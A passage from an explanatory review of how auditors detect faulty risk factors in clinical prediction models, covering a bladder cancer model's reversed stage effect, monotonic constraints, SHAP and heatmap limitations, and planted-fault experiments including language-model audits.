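Abbas and colleagues consider the number of tumours the decisive case. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences in this trial, so the data's overall pattern can't explain why an extra tumour lowered the predicted risk in about a fifth of tests. A likelier reason is noise, since each version of the model learned from only about 350 patients, and trees fitted to so few tend to produce predictions that rise and fall erratically. The violation rate also counts small and large falls equally, so it needs to be read alongside their size.

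A bigger limitation is that the test only counts falls in the prediction, so a model that ignores or underweights stage gets a perfect score of 0%. To find those faults, an auditor also has to record how far the prediction rises.

### Accuracy and calibration

The faulty model had an average AUC of 0.718 and the corrected one 0.723, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). As in the pneumonia data, the test patients showed the same reversed pattern as the training patients. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients with Ta tumours, 28.4% with T1 tumours and 18.8% of those whose stage was carcinoma in situ.

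Calibration showed a different problem. There were 20% fewer recurrences than the model predicted, and its predictions were slightly too close together. The researchers corrected this with Platt recalibration, which adjusts every prediction using the same formula. The calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are spread out correctly, fell from 1.13 to the ideal 1.00. But the formula keeps predictions in the same order, so if a patient's predicted risk fell when the stage got worse, it still fell after recalibration.

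Logistic regression had the same fault. Its coefficient was negative for carcinoma in situ in all 50 versions, for grade in 47 and for stage in 41. In a regression like this, a coefficient has the same sign for every patient, so each factor passes or fails the direction test for all patients alike. With this model, though, anyone who looked up the coefficients would have seen the minus signs, just as the pneumonia team saw the asthma rule.

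### Whether SHAP missed it

Abbas and colleagues write that SHAP could not reveal the reversal. That is true of the usual bar chart, which leaves out the sign of each feature's effect. The paper's top-ten charts colour points by feature value, which can show the direction of an effect, but stage and carcinoma in situ ranked too low to appear in them.

However, the researchers also measured how each factor correlated with its own SHAP value. For stage, the correlation was −0.85, so patients with more advanced tumours usually got lower SHAP values for stage. The correlation was −0.78 for grade, −0.66 for carcinoma in situ, and positive for the other four factors. The three factors with negative correlations were the same three that failed most of their direction tests.

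The error was visible in the paper's explanation for a single patient, a 76-year-old with one small Ta tumour of grade G3, the highest grade. The model predicted a 27.0% risk. According to SHAP, the high grade lowered this prediction by 0.6 percentage points and the low stage raised it by 0.5, although a high grade should raise the risk and a low stage should lower it. The effects are small, but they would have given a urologist who saw them a reason to investigate.

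So the SHAP values contained the warning, but the standard way of displaying them left it out. The paper's abstract is more careful in one place, where it describes only SHAP "magnitude" as blind. Stage was outside the top ten, so someone would still have had to look it up deliberately to find the warning. The direction test also found problems that the signed values missed. For example, the number of tumours had a strong correlation in the expected direction (+0.84), but adding a tumour lowered the predicted risk in a fifth of tests.

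### Monotonic constraints

Abbas and colleagues fixed the model by enforcing the seven directions with what are called monotonic constraints. Under the definition in XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of the program's documentation, the rule for two patients who differ only in stage is

$$f(s,\text{other inputs})\le f(s',\text{other inputs})\quad\text{whenever } s\le s'$$

A decision tree grows by splitting patients into groups, such as Ta and T1, and giving each group a value. The program normally chooses the split that reduces its errors most. Under the constraint, it rejects any split on stage that would give the worse stage a lower value.

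It also has to stop later splits from undoing the rule. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, describe how LightGBM, a similar program, did this at the time. If a split gave 0.3 to the lower side and 0.6 to the upper side, the halfway point, 0.45, became a ceiling for every group that later branched off the lower side. In their example, this held one group at 0.45 when its true value was 0.7, although 0.7 would not have broken the rule. A constraint in the right direction can therefore still weaken a factor's effect. Their more exact method reaches 0.7 but is slower.

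The constraints reduced violations to zero for all seven factors in the bladder cancer model. They guarantee this result, so it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about stage. The table shows what happened to the three factors that had been mostly reversed.

| Known factor | SHAP correlation before | SHAP correlation after | Importance rank after, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour stage | −0.85 | +0.88 | 17 |
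| Tumour grade | −0.78 | +0.91 | 15 |
| Carcinoma in situ | −0.66 | +0.67 | 18 |

The corrected model nearly ignores all three because the constraint conflicts with the data. Recurrence fell with stage in this trial, so the constraint forbade most of the splits on stage that would have reduced the model's errors. XGBoost's developers warn that, with some settings, constraints can rule out every available split, and the program then makes none. If stage were the only input, with recurrence rates of 45.1%, 28.4% and 18.8% from lowest stage to highest, the best fit that never falls with stage would be a flat line at the overall average, 35.2%.

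The correlations after the correction look excellent, but a correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how much. An auditor who checked only the direction test and the sign of the SHAP values would conclude that the model now handled stage properly.

### Is no effect safer than a reversed one?

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint "silences" the three factors and defend this as correct. They suspect that the treatment paradox reversed the stage effect, with T1 tumours getting the stronger treatment. If so, a model with no stage effect would do less harm than one with a reversed effect at a hospital that treats patients differently.

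The trial's figures partly support this. A model that copied the trial's rates would give a T1 patient a recurrence risk of 28.4%, and one that ignored stage would give 35.2%. At a hospital that had run out of the stronger treatment, and where T1 tumours recurred at least as often as Ta tumours did in BOXIT, both estimates would be too low, but 35.2% would be closer. At a hospital that treats its patients as BOXIT did, 28.4% is the better estimate.

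An ignored factor is also harder to notice than a reversed one. A doctor who enters carcinoma in situ and sees the risk drop by 20 points will probably stop trusting the model. If the risk barely moves, the doctor may assume that the model has used the finding because the form asked for it. A hospital using the corrected model would need to tell its doctors that stage barely affects the predictions. A constraint settles only the sign of the effect, so the alternative is to take its size from outside the data, as an expert does when redrawing a curve by hand.

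The reversed effect of stage could also persist through another input. The corrected model kept its AUC by relying on the 11 inputs without constraints. Abbas and colleagues had removed inputs that combined stage or carcinoma in situ with other information, so that the model couldn't use them to bypass the constraints. But they kept the input recording whether patients had received induction treatment, a first course of drugs placed in the bladder. Kelly and colleagues report that in BOXIT, 82% of high-risk patients completed such a course of BCG, an immune treatment made from weakened bacteria, compared with 12% of intermediate-risk patients. The direction test holds treatment fixed when it changes stage, so it can't show whether the model still gives T1 patients lower risks through the treatment input. Comparing the model's average predictions for real Ta and T1 patients would show whether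 it does.

The unchanged AUC is weak evidence that the constraints were right. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) tested constraints in models that predict whether borrowers will default. Across five datasets, sensible constraints lowered XGBoost's AUC by an average of 0.9%, and deliberately reversed ones lowered it by 8.6%. But in the smallest dataset, with 1,000 borrowers, even the reversed constraints lowered AUC by only 2.5%, which was not distinguishable from zero. BOXIT had fewer than half as many people, so its AUC might not have fallen noticeably even if the constraints had been wrong.

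*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) used a survey of clinicians to choose constraints for a prostate cancer model, and also found that the constraints didn't reduce performance. This makes it more plausible that such corrections often leave performance intact, but it doesn't show that the clinicians' expectations were correct.

### Whether the expectation was right

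The reversal is a fault only if advanced tumours should have a higher predicted risk of recurrence in patients like these, and the evidence for that is weaker than it looks.

The EORTC tables date from 2006 and are based on 2,596 patients. *Nomograms in Urologic Oncology* lists their limitations: only 7% of the patients had BCG, most did not have a second operation to check for remaining tumour, and the tables left out patients with carcinoma in situ alone. In BOXIT, most high-risk patients had BCG, and every patient with a T1 tumour had a second operation. *Risk Prediction Scores for Recurrence and Progression of Non-Muscle Invasive Bladder Cancer* notes that the tables include only two stages, Ta and T1. The tables therefore don't support ranking carcinoma in situ as a worse stage than T1, which Abbas and colleagues do when they report that recurrence falls with stage.

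The European risk groups, the other source of directions, predict progression, or growth of the cancer into the muscle, but not recurrence. The European Association of Urology's *Predicting Disease Recurrence and Progression* recommends a different model for patients on maintenance BCG, which is given in repeated courses over one to three years. In 1,812 such patients without carcinoma in situ, the strongest predictors of recurrence were the rate of earlier recurrences and the number of tumours. Stage and grade were the strongest predictors of progression and of death from bladder cancer.

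On this evidence, a recurrence model that gives stage little weight might be about right. But the evidence doesn't justify a reversed effect, and it applies to only some of the BOXIT patients. In the high-risk group, 61% were on maintenance BCG at four months and 13% at three years.

Nobody knows why T1 tumours recurred less often in BOXIT. If the treatment paradox fully explains it, the extra treatment must have prevented at least 37% of the recurrences that T1 patients would otherwise have had, which is the reduction needed to bring a risk of 45.1% down to 28.4%. Abbas and colleagues couldn't test this because the trial had no measure of treatment intensity sufficiently independent of cancer severity.

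The trial's entry rules may have contributed to the reversal. BOXIT did not admit low-risk patients, so people with Ta tumours needed some other risk factor to join, such as several tumours or an earlier recurrence. *Effects of Bladder Cancer on UK Healthcare Costs* (Cox, Saramago and colleagues, 2020) reports that 51% of BOXIT's intermediate-risk patients had a history of this kind of cancer, compared with 28% of its high-risk patients. Abbas and colleagues say they have ruled out selection bias because the pattern was the same in all 472 patients. This rules out bias from their own exclusion of 37 patients, but not from the rules that decided who joined the trial. The entry rules are unlikely to explain the reversal fully, since the regression usually reversed stage even when its inputs included earlier recurrences and the number of tumours.

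Almost all the difference in recurrence between Ta and T1 tumours in BOXIT was among patients taking celecoxib, the drug the trial was testing. In the celecoxib group, Kelly and colleagues recorded recurrences in 46 of 113 patients with Ta tumours alone (41%) and 18 of 83 with T1 tumours alone (22%). In the placebo group, the figures were 37 of 96 (39%) and 35 of 95 (37%). This comparison was exploratory and the result could be due to chance, but it means the model may have learned something peculiar to this trial. It also means that extra treatment for T1 tumours is not an obvious explanation, because patients in both groups received it. However, Abbas and colleagues report that T1 tumours also recurred less often than Ta tumours in PHOTO, another British trial.

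The sample was too small to answer such questions. Abbas and colleagues used a standard method to calculate that a model with 18 inputs needs 1,454 patients, and that their 435 were enough for about five inputs. A five-input version did as well as the full model, with an AUC of 0.727. The researchers had no data from outside the trial, and they say the model needs testing elsewhere before any hospital uses it.

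The choice of outcome matters most for how a hospital would use the model. In BOXIT, a small new tumour in the lining and a cancer that had spread into the muscle both counted as recurrences. Abbas and colleagues calculate that, if doctors inspected the bladders of patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the corrected model would avoid 7 more inspections per 100 patients than the EORTC tables. Some of the patients who skipped an inspection could have T1 tumours, because stage has little effect on the model's predictions. About 20% of patients on maintenance BCG for high-grade T1 tumours progressed within five years. Doctors deciding who can safely skip an inspection therefore need to consider stage, even if it has little effect on recurrence.

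## Whether explanation methods find planted faults

Researchers can't use the bladder cancer model to measure how well SHAP finds errors, because nobody knows for certain which of the model's odd effects are errors. They get round this by planting a fault, or deliberately building an error into a model. They can then count how often an explanation method finds the fault, and run the same method on a sound model to count false alarms. The test is fair only if the model has the fault. A network trained on misleading images might not learn to use the misleading cue, and an explanation that left the cue out would then be correct. Careful researchers therefore check the model's behaviour before judging the explanation. Planted faults tend to be larger and tidier than natural ones, so success rates in these experiments are probably close to the best case.

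### Backgrounds, labels and weights

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, on image classifiers. To plant one fault, they pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps revealed this. Their visual similarity to the heatmap expected from a network that used only the background was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical.

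Other faults were harder to see. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, and compared the heatmaps for those images with heatmaps from a network that had learned the right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a heatmap would have given little sign that the label was wrong. They also replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output end. The heatmaps from one family of methods, which includes guided backpropagation, hardly changed, so those methods can't reveal a fault in the layers that make the final decision.

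The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier and to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend it. A sound classifier got a median of 3 or 4, depending on the explanation method, and one that relied on image backgrounds got 2 or 3. Most testers noticed that its heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the image, but some still recommended it. They firmly rejected the other faulty classifiers, but mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong, which a doctor usually can't do with a predicted risk.

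### Faults the user doesn't know about

In the background experiment, the researchers knew what the heatmap ought to show. In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know this. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. To create such networks, they trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

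When an X-ray contained the tag, the faulty networks' heatmaps usually highlighted it, but so did the sound networks' heatmaps. For hand X-rays, the heatmaps' similarity to one showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for faulty networks and 0.46 to 0.61 for sound ones. For dog photographs, the simplest method produced higher similarity for sound networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

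The other two types of explanation worked only if the user already suspected the right cue. Concept probing revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers probed for them, with fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it detected the blur poorly even then. Training-example ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Tagged images ranked higher for a faulty network, but the user could see this only by starting from a tagged image.

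In a study of 200 people, participants who were not warned about possible cues gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. Among participants who were warned, only those using concept probing rejected the faulty classifiers, giving them a median rating of 2.

Someone checking for an ignored risk factor has the advantage of knowing what to look for. But the explanation also has to look different when the model doesn't use the factor, and the false alarms suggest that heatmaps often look the same either way. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this directly by training networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark; in the second, half of each did; in the third, none did. Only the networks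 trained on the first version learned the watermark as a clue to the animal, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, even for networks trained on images without watermarks. Whether the watermark had helped indicate which animal was shown or was equally common in images of both animals explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance score. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures.

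### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the 2022 experiment had used a poor measure, because visual similarity has no obvious pass mark and can't be compared with the different scores used for concepts and training examples. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 on the measure of finding a known cue.

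Their alternative replaces the user with a trained classifier:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted cue and 100 that don't.
2. Generate explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind.

The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The noise heatmaps scored 0.51. The table shows the scores for real explanation methods on pictures of simple shapes, with a square, a stripe or random noise as the planted cue.

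| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Training-example ranking | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

For 3D shapes, heatmaps identified the faulty networks almost perfectly, even when the picture lacked the cue and showed a shape that had never been paired with it. People could see nothing unusual in those heatmaps.

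The two results are compatible, because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person could use the explanation and Cardozo and colleagues asked whether it contained any usable information. There is some evidence for the later result in the earlier figures. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four attribution methods produced only weakly similar heatmaps for faulty and sound networks (0.35 to 0.39). But a user with one network and nothing to compare it with couldn't have known what the difference meant.

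Calling the cue "unknown" also overstates what the classifier achieved, because it had learned from 140 labelled networks, half of them with the same cue. A hospital that buys one sepsis model has no such collection. The reply is a good reason to look for better ways of reading explanations, but it doesn't show that doctors can find such faults with the explanations they see now.

### The stroke trial audit

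These experiments used images, and most of the planted cues were things a network shouldn't use. Liu and Yang's stroke audit, which produced the long lists of problems for glass-box models, is closer to a check on risk factors. It used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Liu and Yang trained four models (logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) to predict death within six months, and another four to predict death or dependency. The models used 25 facts recorded when patients joined the trial, and all eight had AUCs of about 0.79.

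They made three faulty copies of each model by adding a term δ to its log-odds:

$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

| Planted fault | What δ does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Subtracts 1.0 for patients with two or three chosen characteristics | Women who have lost half their field of vision |
| Reversed factor | Flips the effect of an established risk factor | Drowsiness lowers the risk of death |
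| Implausible step | Adds or subtracts 1.0 above a cut-off | Risk of death drops above age 78 |

Subtracting 1.0 from the log-odds divides the odds by 2.7, which turns a 20% risk into 8%.

GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which were faulty. It had no patient data, but it could write code that sent invented patients to a model and returned the predictions. A typical audit took 16 minutes. The language model had to list problems in a fixed format, so that a program could judge them by rules written before the audits began:

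- For a subgroup, the patients in both the reported and the planted group had to make up at least half of those in either, and the reported shift had to be −0.5 or lower.
- For a reversal, the report had to name the right factor as having the wrong direction.
- For a step, the report had to give the right input and the right sign, and place the cut-off within 10% of the input's range.

It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68. The three audits of each model either all found the fault or all missed it, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

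Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary script that queried the models in the same way. It searched for groups with unexpectedly low predictions, calculated the average effect of ten established risk factors and flagged any that were negative, and looked for large jumps. It found all 24 faults. The comparison favours the script, because Liu and Yang knew which three kinds of fault to look for and gave it the list of risk factors, which the language model had to supply from its own knowledge. Still, an auditor who already has a list of known risk factors may not need a language model to check them.

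### The fault it missed and the faults it imagined

GPT-6 Astra missed only one fault, the reversed effect of visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are), and missed it in all three audits. In the clean logistic regression for death, this disorder raised the log-odds by an average of 0.29 (an odds ratio of 1.34). The fault made it lower them by the same amount (an odds ratio of 0.75). This was the smallest reversal in the study, and the others flipped effects of between 0.44 and 1.75.

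The language model probably measured a slightly protective effect but didn't identify it as wrong. It also had to write a formula that reproduced each model's predictions, and for the logistic regressions these formulas explained an average of 99.5% of the variation.

It also reported many other problems. The program checked each report against the model's average behaviour. A reported step, for example, passed only if the average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 in log-odds at the cut-off. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Liu and Yang later found that most of the failed reports described something real but small, or true of only some patients. The other 164, 15% of all checked reports, described something they couldn't find in the model.

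Reports that a factor had the wrong direction did much worse than average. The program could check 113 of them, and only 22 passed, at least 21 of which were the planted reversals. Another 62, more than half, weren't found in the model. Being listed first wasn't a reliable sign either. In 21 of the 24 audits of clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem, and the first one listed passed the check in only 6. Anyone who can query the model can check a claim of wrong direction in seconds with a direction test on the named factor.

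### What an omission would have looked like

None of the 24 faults simply removed a known factor's effect, although the formula for the reversals could easily have done so. It can be written as

$$\delta(x)=-k\,\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

*x*_ref is the same patient with the factor set to a reference value, such as "not drowsy", so the term in brackets is the factor's effect on that patient. Liu and Yang used *k* = 2, which subtracts the effect twice and so reverses it. Smaller values would have planted the other faults. The table shows a hypothetical patient whose risk is 20% without the factor and for whom the factor should add 0.8 to the log-odds.

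| *k* | Fault | Effect of the factor | Predicted risk with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | +0.8 | 35.7% |
| 0.5 | Underweighted | +0.4 | 27.2% |
| 1 | Ignored | 0 | 20.0% |
| 2 | Reversed | −0.8 | 10.1% |

The middle two rows would probably have been harder for GPT-6 Astra. Removing an effect changes the log-odds only half as much as reversing it, and GPT-6 Astra had already missed the smallest reversal. The prompt also listed the kinds of problem to look for: an effect in the wrong direction, a group whose risk differs from what their other inputs imply, and a sudden step. An ignored factor has no effect in either direction. Patients who have it get exactly the risk that their other inputs imply, when their predicted risk should differ.

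The script would have passed such a model too because, like the direction test, it flagged a known factor only if its effect went the wrong way.

The under-predicted subgroups are the planted faults most like an omitted risk factor. Subtracting 1.0 for women who have lost half their field of vision could cancel most of what that sign normally adds, so that the model nearly ignores it in women. GPT-6 Astra found all eight subgroup faults. But men with the same sign still get the full increase, which leaves a difference between men and women to find that would not exist if the model ignored the sign in everyone.

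Liu and Yang acknowledge that the faults were large and that the prompt named their types, so the study doesn't show what a language model finds when it isn't told what kind of fault to expect.

A fault made by adding a term to a finished model is also tidier than one learned from bad data. Liu and Yang (2026) had earlier tested a learned fault in *Computation, not weight access*. They simulated 20,000 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and lowered the recorded death rate among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying relatives home and nobody recorded the deaths. The trained network underestimated these women's log-odds of death by 1.6. GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six audits in which it could run code, whether it saw the network's weights or only its predictions. On a network without the fault, it raised one false alarm in six audits. A script found nearly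 the same group in under a second, but put the age boundary at 70.

### Tests that do plant an omission

Two recent experiments include inputs that a model ignores. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand so that they would know the correct attributions. In one network, some inputs raise the score of every answer equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Six of the seven attribution methods, including two that estimate Shapley values, correctly gave these inputs no importance. The seventh, DeepLIFT, failed because of a mistake in a popular software library, and gave the right answer once the researchers corrected for it.

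So an attribution can show that an input has no effect, at least in a simple network. Results were worse for a network where one input can cancel another, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. The two methods that estimate Shapley values had average squared errors of 0.055 and 0.47, so the choice of software made a large difference.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted omissions in networks that screen requests for radiotherapy plans. The networks should send a request to a physicist if it breaks any of four rules. A request breaks one of these rules if its dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows. In the training data for three networks, every request that broke this rule also named a body structure missing from the patient's file. The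 networks could get all these cases right by checking for missing structures, and they learned to ignore the cord limit. When the cord limit was the only problem, they wrongly approved at least 99.9% of requests for automated planning. Test cases in which every request that broke the cord rule also named a missing structure wouldn't have revealed this.

The researchers hid each of the four rules this way in three networks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the written rules and each network's 433 weights and biases, but no way to run code. It identified the ignored rule in all 12 networks. It also tried four networks, one for each rule, without the weights and with at most 150 test requests. It found the ignored rule in all four, taking two to three minutes for each.

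Simpler methods did just as well. A network that ignores a rule tends to have weak connections from that rule's inputs, so a basic calculation of connection strength identified all 12. Another method was to run every network in the study on about 400,000 requests and compare its decisions with the rules. This took 0.4 seconds and separated all the faulty networks from the sound ones.

These omissions were easier to find than an ignored risk factor would be. The language model was given exact rules, whereas a cohort study gives an approximate odds ratio that may vary with age. The networks also had only eight inputs. The researchers didn't test SHAP on them. Opus 5.5 also had trouble recognising sound networks. Of five sound networks, it judged two to be sound, judged a third sound only tentatively when forced to answer, reported a nonexistent fault in the fourth and never reached a verdict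 on the fifth.

Four networks from the pilot stage also had an omission that nobody had planted. They wrongly approved about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Opus 5.5 found the planted omission in all four but didn't report the unplanted one, even though its instructions included the rule about missing structures.

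## Whether image explanations show that a sign of disease is unused

An auditor can test whether a model uses a diabetes diagnosis by changing one entry in a patient's record. This is harder with an image, where a sign such as a bone spur is a pattern across thousands of pixels. To find out whether the network responds to that pattern, auditors usually use a heatmap, but the network may still use a sign that the heatmap leaves uncoloured, or "cold".

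### How a heatmap is made

The simplest heatmaps use gradients. A network turns an image into a score for each possible diagnosis, and the software calculates how much one of those scores would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

$$\text{heat at pixel }(a,b)=\left|\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}\right|$$

Here *x* is the image and *h*ₖ(*x*) is the score for diagnosis *k*. A pixel is hot if changing it slightly would change the score.

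The trouble is that a prediction can depend heavily on a sign without responding to tiny changes in it. Suppose a network looks for bone spurs on the left and right of a knee and calculates its arthritis score as

$$\text{score}=\min(1,\;L+R)$$

where *L* and *R* are 1 for a clear spur and 0 for none. If a knee has both spurs, the score is 1, and it stays at 1 if either spur becomes a little fainter. Both gradients are zero, so both spurs are cold, yet removing the two together would drop the score to 0. This is called saturation, and Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, list it among the main drawbacks of gradient heatmaps. Occlusion, a method that covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the score, would also miss these spurs, because covering either one changes nothing.

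Integrated gradients would find the spurs in the knee example. This method starts from a blank image, often a black one, and gradually fades in the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. The network's score rises until the spurs are half visible and then stops, so each spur gets 0.5. But if the starting image is black, a pixel that is black in the real image doesn't change, so it gets zero whatever the network does with it. A collapsed lung appears on an X-ray as a dark area where air has replaced lung tissue, so this method could fail to highlight much of it.

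Grad-CAM, which is widely used in medical imaging, has a different weakness in that its maps are too coarse to show small signs. The last layers of an image network contain small maps that each respond to a different pattern. Grad-CAM weights these maps by how much the score depends on them, adds them up, and stretches the result over the image. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) note in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* that a Grad-CAM map is typically 14 by 14 cells, while a chest X-ray is about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell therefore covers about 20,000 pixels, so the map can't separate a small nodule from the tissue around it. Standard Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so a sign that wrongly lowers the score looks the same as one the network doesn't use.

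Some signs of disease have no single location for an image explanation to highlight. For example, doctors look for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, partly by comparing the widths of the optic disc and the optic cup. The disc is the visible head of the nerve, and the cup is a hollow in its centre. If a network measured the ratio of these widths perfectly, the explanation might highlight the edge of the cup, the edge of the disc, or both.

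A normal result is even harder to explain. Zang, Hormel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis based on Biomarker Activation Map* that a network identifies a scan without serious eye disease by the absence of damage, which has no particular location in the image. So if a network misses a sign of disease and wrongly clears a patient, a heatmap for "healthy" is unlikely to show that sign.

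### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues tested how well heatmaps from seven methods located ten findings on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group did the same to show how closely experts agree. The researchers measured overlap with the first pair's outlines and the hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's hottest pixel (or the point a radiologist chose) fell inside those outlines.

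Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was on average 27% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76% lower. On two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), its overlap was better than the radiologists'.

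The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the most puzzling. The network recognised X-rays containing a device with an AUC of 0.969, but among X-rays where it had correctly identified one, the heatmap's hottest pixel was on the device only 36% of the time. The network may have relied on the device while the heatmap highlighted the wrong place, or it may have relied on something that tends to accompany a device, in which case the heatmap was right. Saporta and colleagues say their comparison can't separate these explanations, and conclude that heatmaps shouldn't be used to judge whether a network uses the right part of an image.

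Results are even worse for three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the scan slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

| Scans | Network's AUC | Maps marking the right slice | Maps marking the core |
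|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Lung CT | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The knee network was so inaccurate that it may have made little use of the torn cartilage it was supposed to find. The other two networks were accurate, so their maps are more likely to have missed signs that the networks used, but one radiologist's yes-or-no judgements aren't enough to confirm this.

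In the same study, the researchers built a transformer, a type of network that assigns a weight, called attention, to each part of its input. Its attention maps marked the right slice in 136 of 150 cases and the core in 57. The transformer was also more accurate than the older networks on all three kinds of scan, though the difference for lung CT could be due to chance. Since the researchers changed both the network and the type of map, the maps may have been better because the transformer used the lesions more, because the new type of map showed more faithfully what the network used, or both.

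Other studies have found a much closer match. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 (where 1 is perfect) between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 lung images. Most of the lesions the maps missed were faint or under 3 mm across. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians judged that 95 of 100 chest X-ray heatmaps at least partly matched the expected region, but the sample included only correct predictions.

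Even a close match doesn't show which sign in the highlighted area the network used, as in the earlier example of the heart and the pacemaker wire.

### Glaucoma networks on outside data

Sigut and colleagues looked for patterns across many heatmaps. They trained 20 networks on photographs of the optic nerve, divided the optic disc into six sectors, and treated everything outside it as a seventh region. They then calculated how often each region was the most important one on a heatmap. Glaucoma usually thins the rim around the cup first at its lower and upper edges on the side nearer the temple, so heatmaps from a network that uses this sign should often highlight those two sectors.

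The table shows results averaged over seven heatmap methods for images that the networks classified as glaucoma. It omits the two sectors at the upper and lower edges on the nose side. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for sick eyes and for healthy eyes, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Own images | REFUGE | DRISHTI-GS1 | G1020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temple side | 17.2% | 14.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
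| Upper temple side | 10.3% | 7.1% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Middle of temple side | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 25.1% |
| Middle of nose side | 15.9% | 17.8% | 22.1% | 16.9% |
| Outside the disc | 16.6% | 23.9% | 14.6% | 28.2% |
| Balanced accuracy of the best networks | 93–97% | 85–89% | 79–85% | 50–53% |

On Sigut and colleagues' own images, the two most important sectors were both on the temple side, which they consider roughly in line with medical criteria. On the three outside datasets, this agreement disappeared and accuracy fell. They suspect that the loss of agreement and the drop in accuracy are connected.

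However, the hottest area doesn't reliably show whether a network has found the signs of disease. On G1020, the networks did no better than chance and the area outside the disc was most often the hottest, which is consistent with a failure to find those signs. But that area was also the hottest on REFUGE, where the networks did well. It may have helped them detect glaucoma, because the nerve fibres around the disc can also show damage from the disease. Sigut and colleagues suggest that saturation, or features doctors don't yet know about, could also explain the disagreement.

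Which sectors appear important also depends on the explanation method. For the same network, the sector rankings from plain gradients and integrated gradients had a median correlation of only 0.40, and Grad-CAM and occlusion agreed even less with each other or with the other methods. An auditor who checks only one map may therefore call a sign unused because of the method, when another map might rank its sector highly.

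### Concept activation vectors

Concept probing avoids the problem of location by asking about a named sign wherever it appears. The best-known version, by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, works as follows:

1. Collect images that show the sign and images that don't.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity in one of its layers.
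3. Fit a straight boundary that separates the two sets of activity. The direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the images with the sign, is the concept activation vector.
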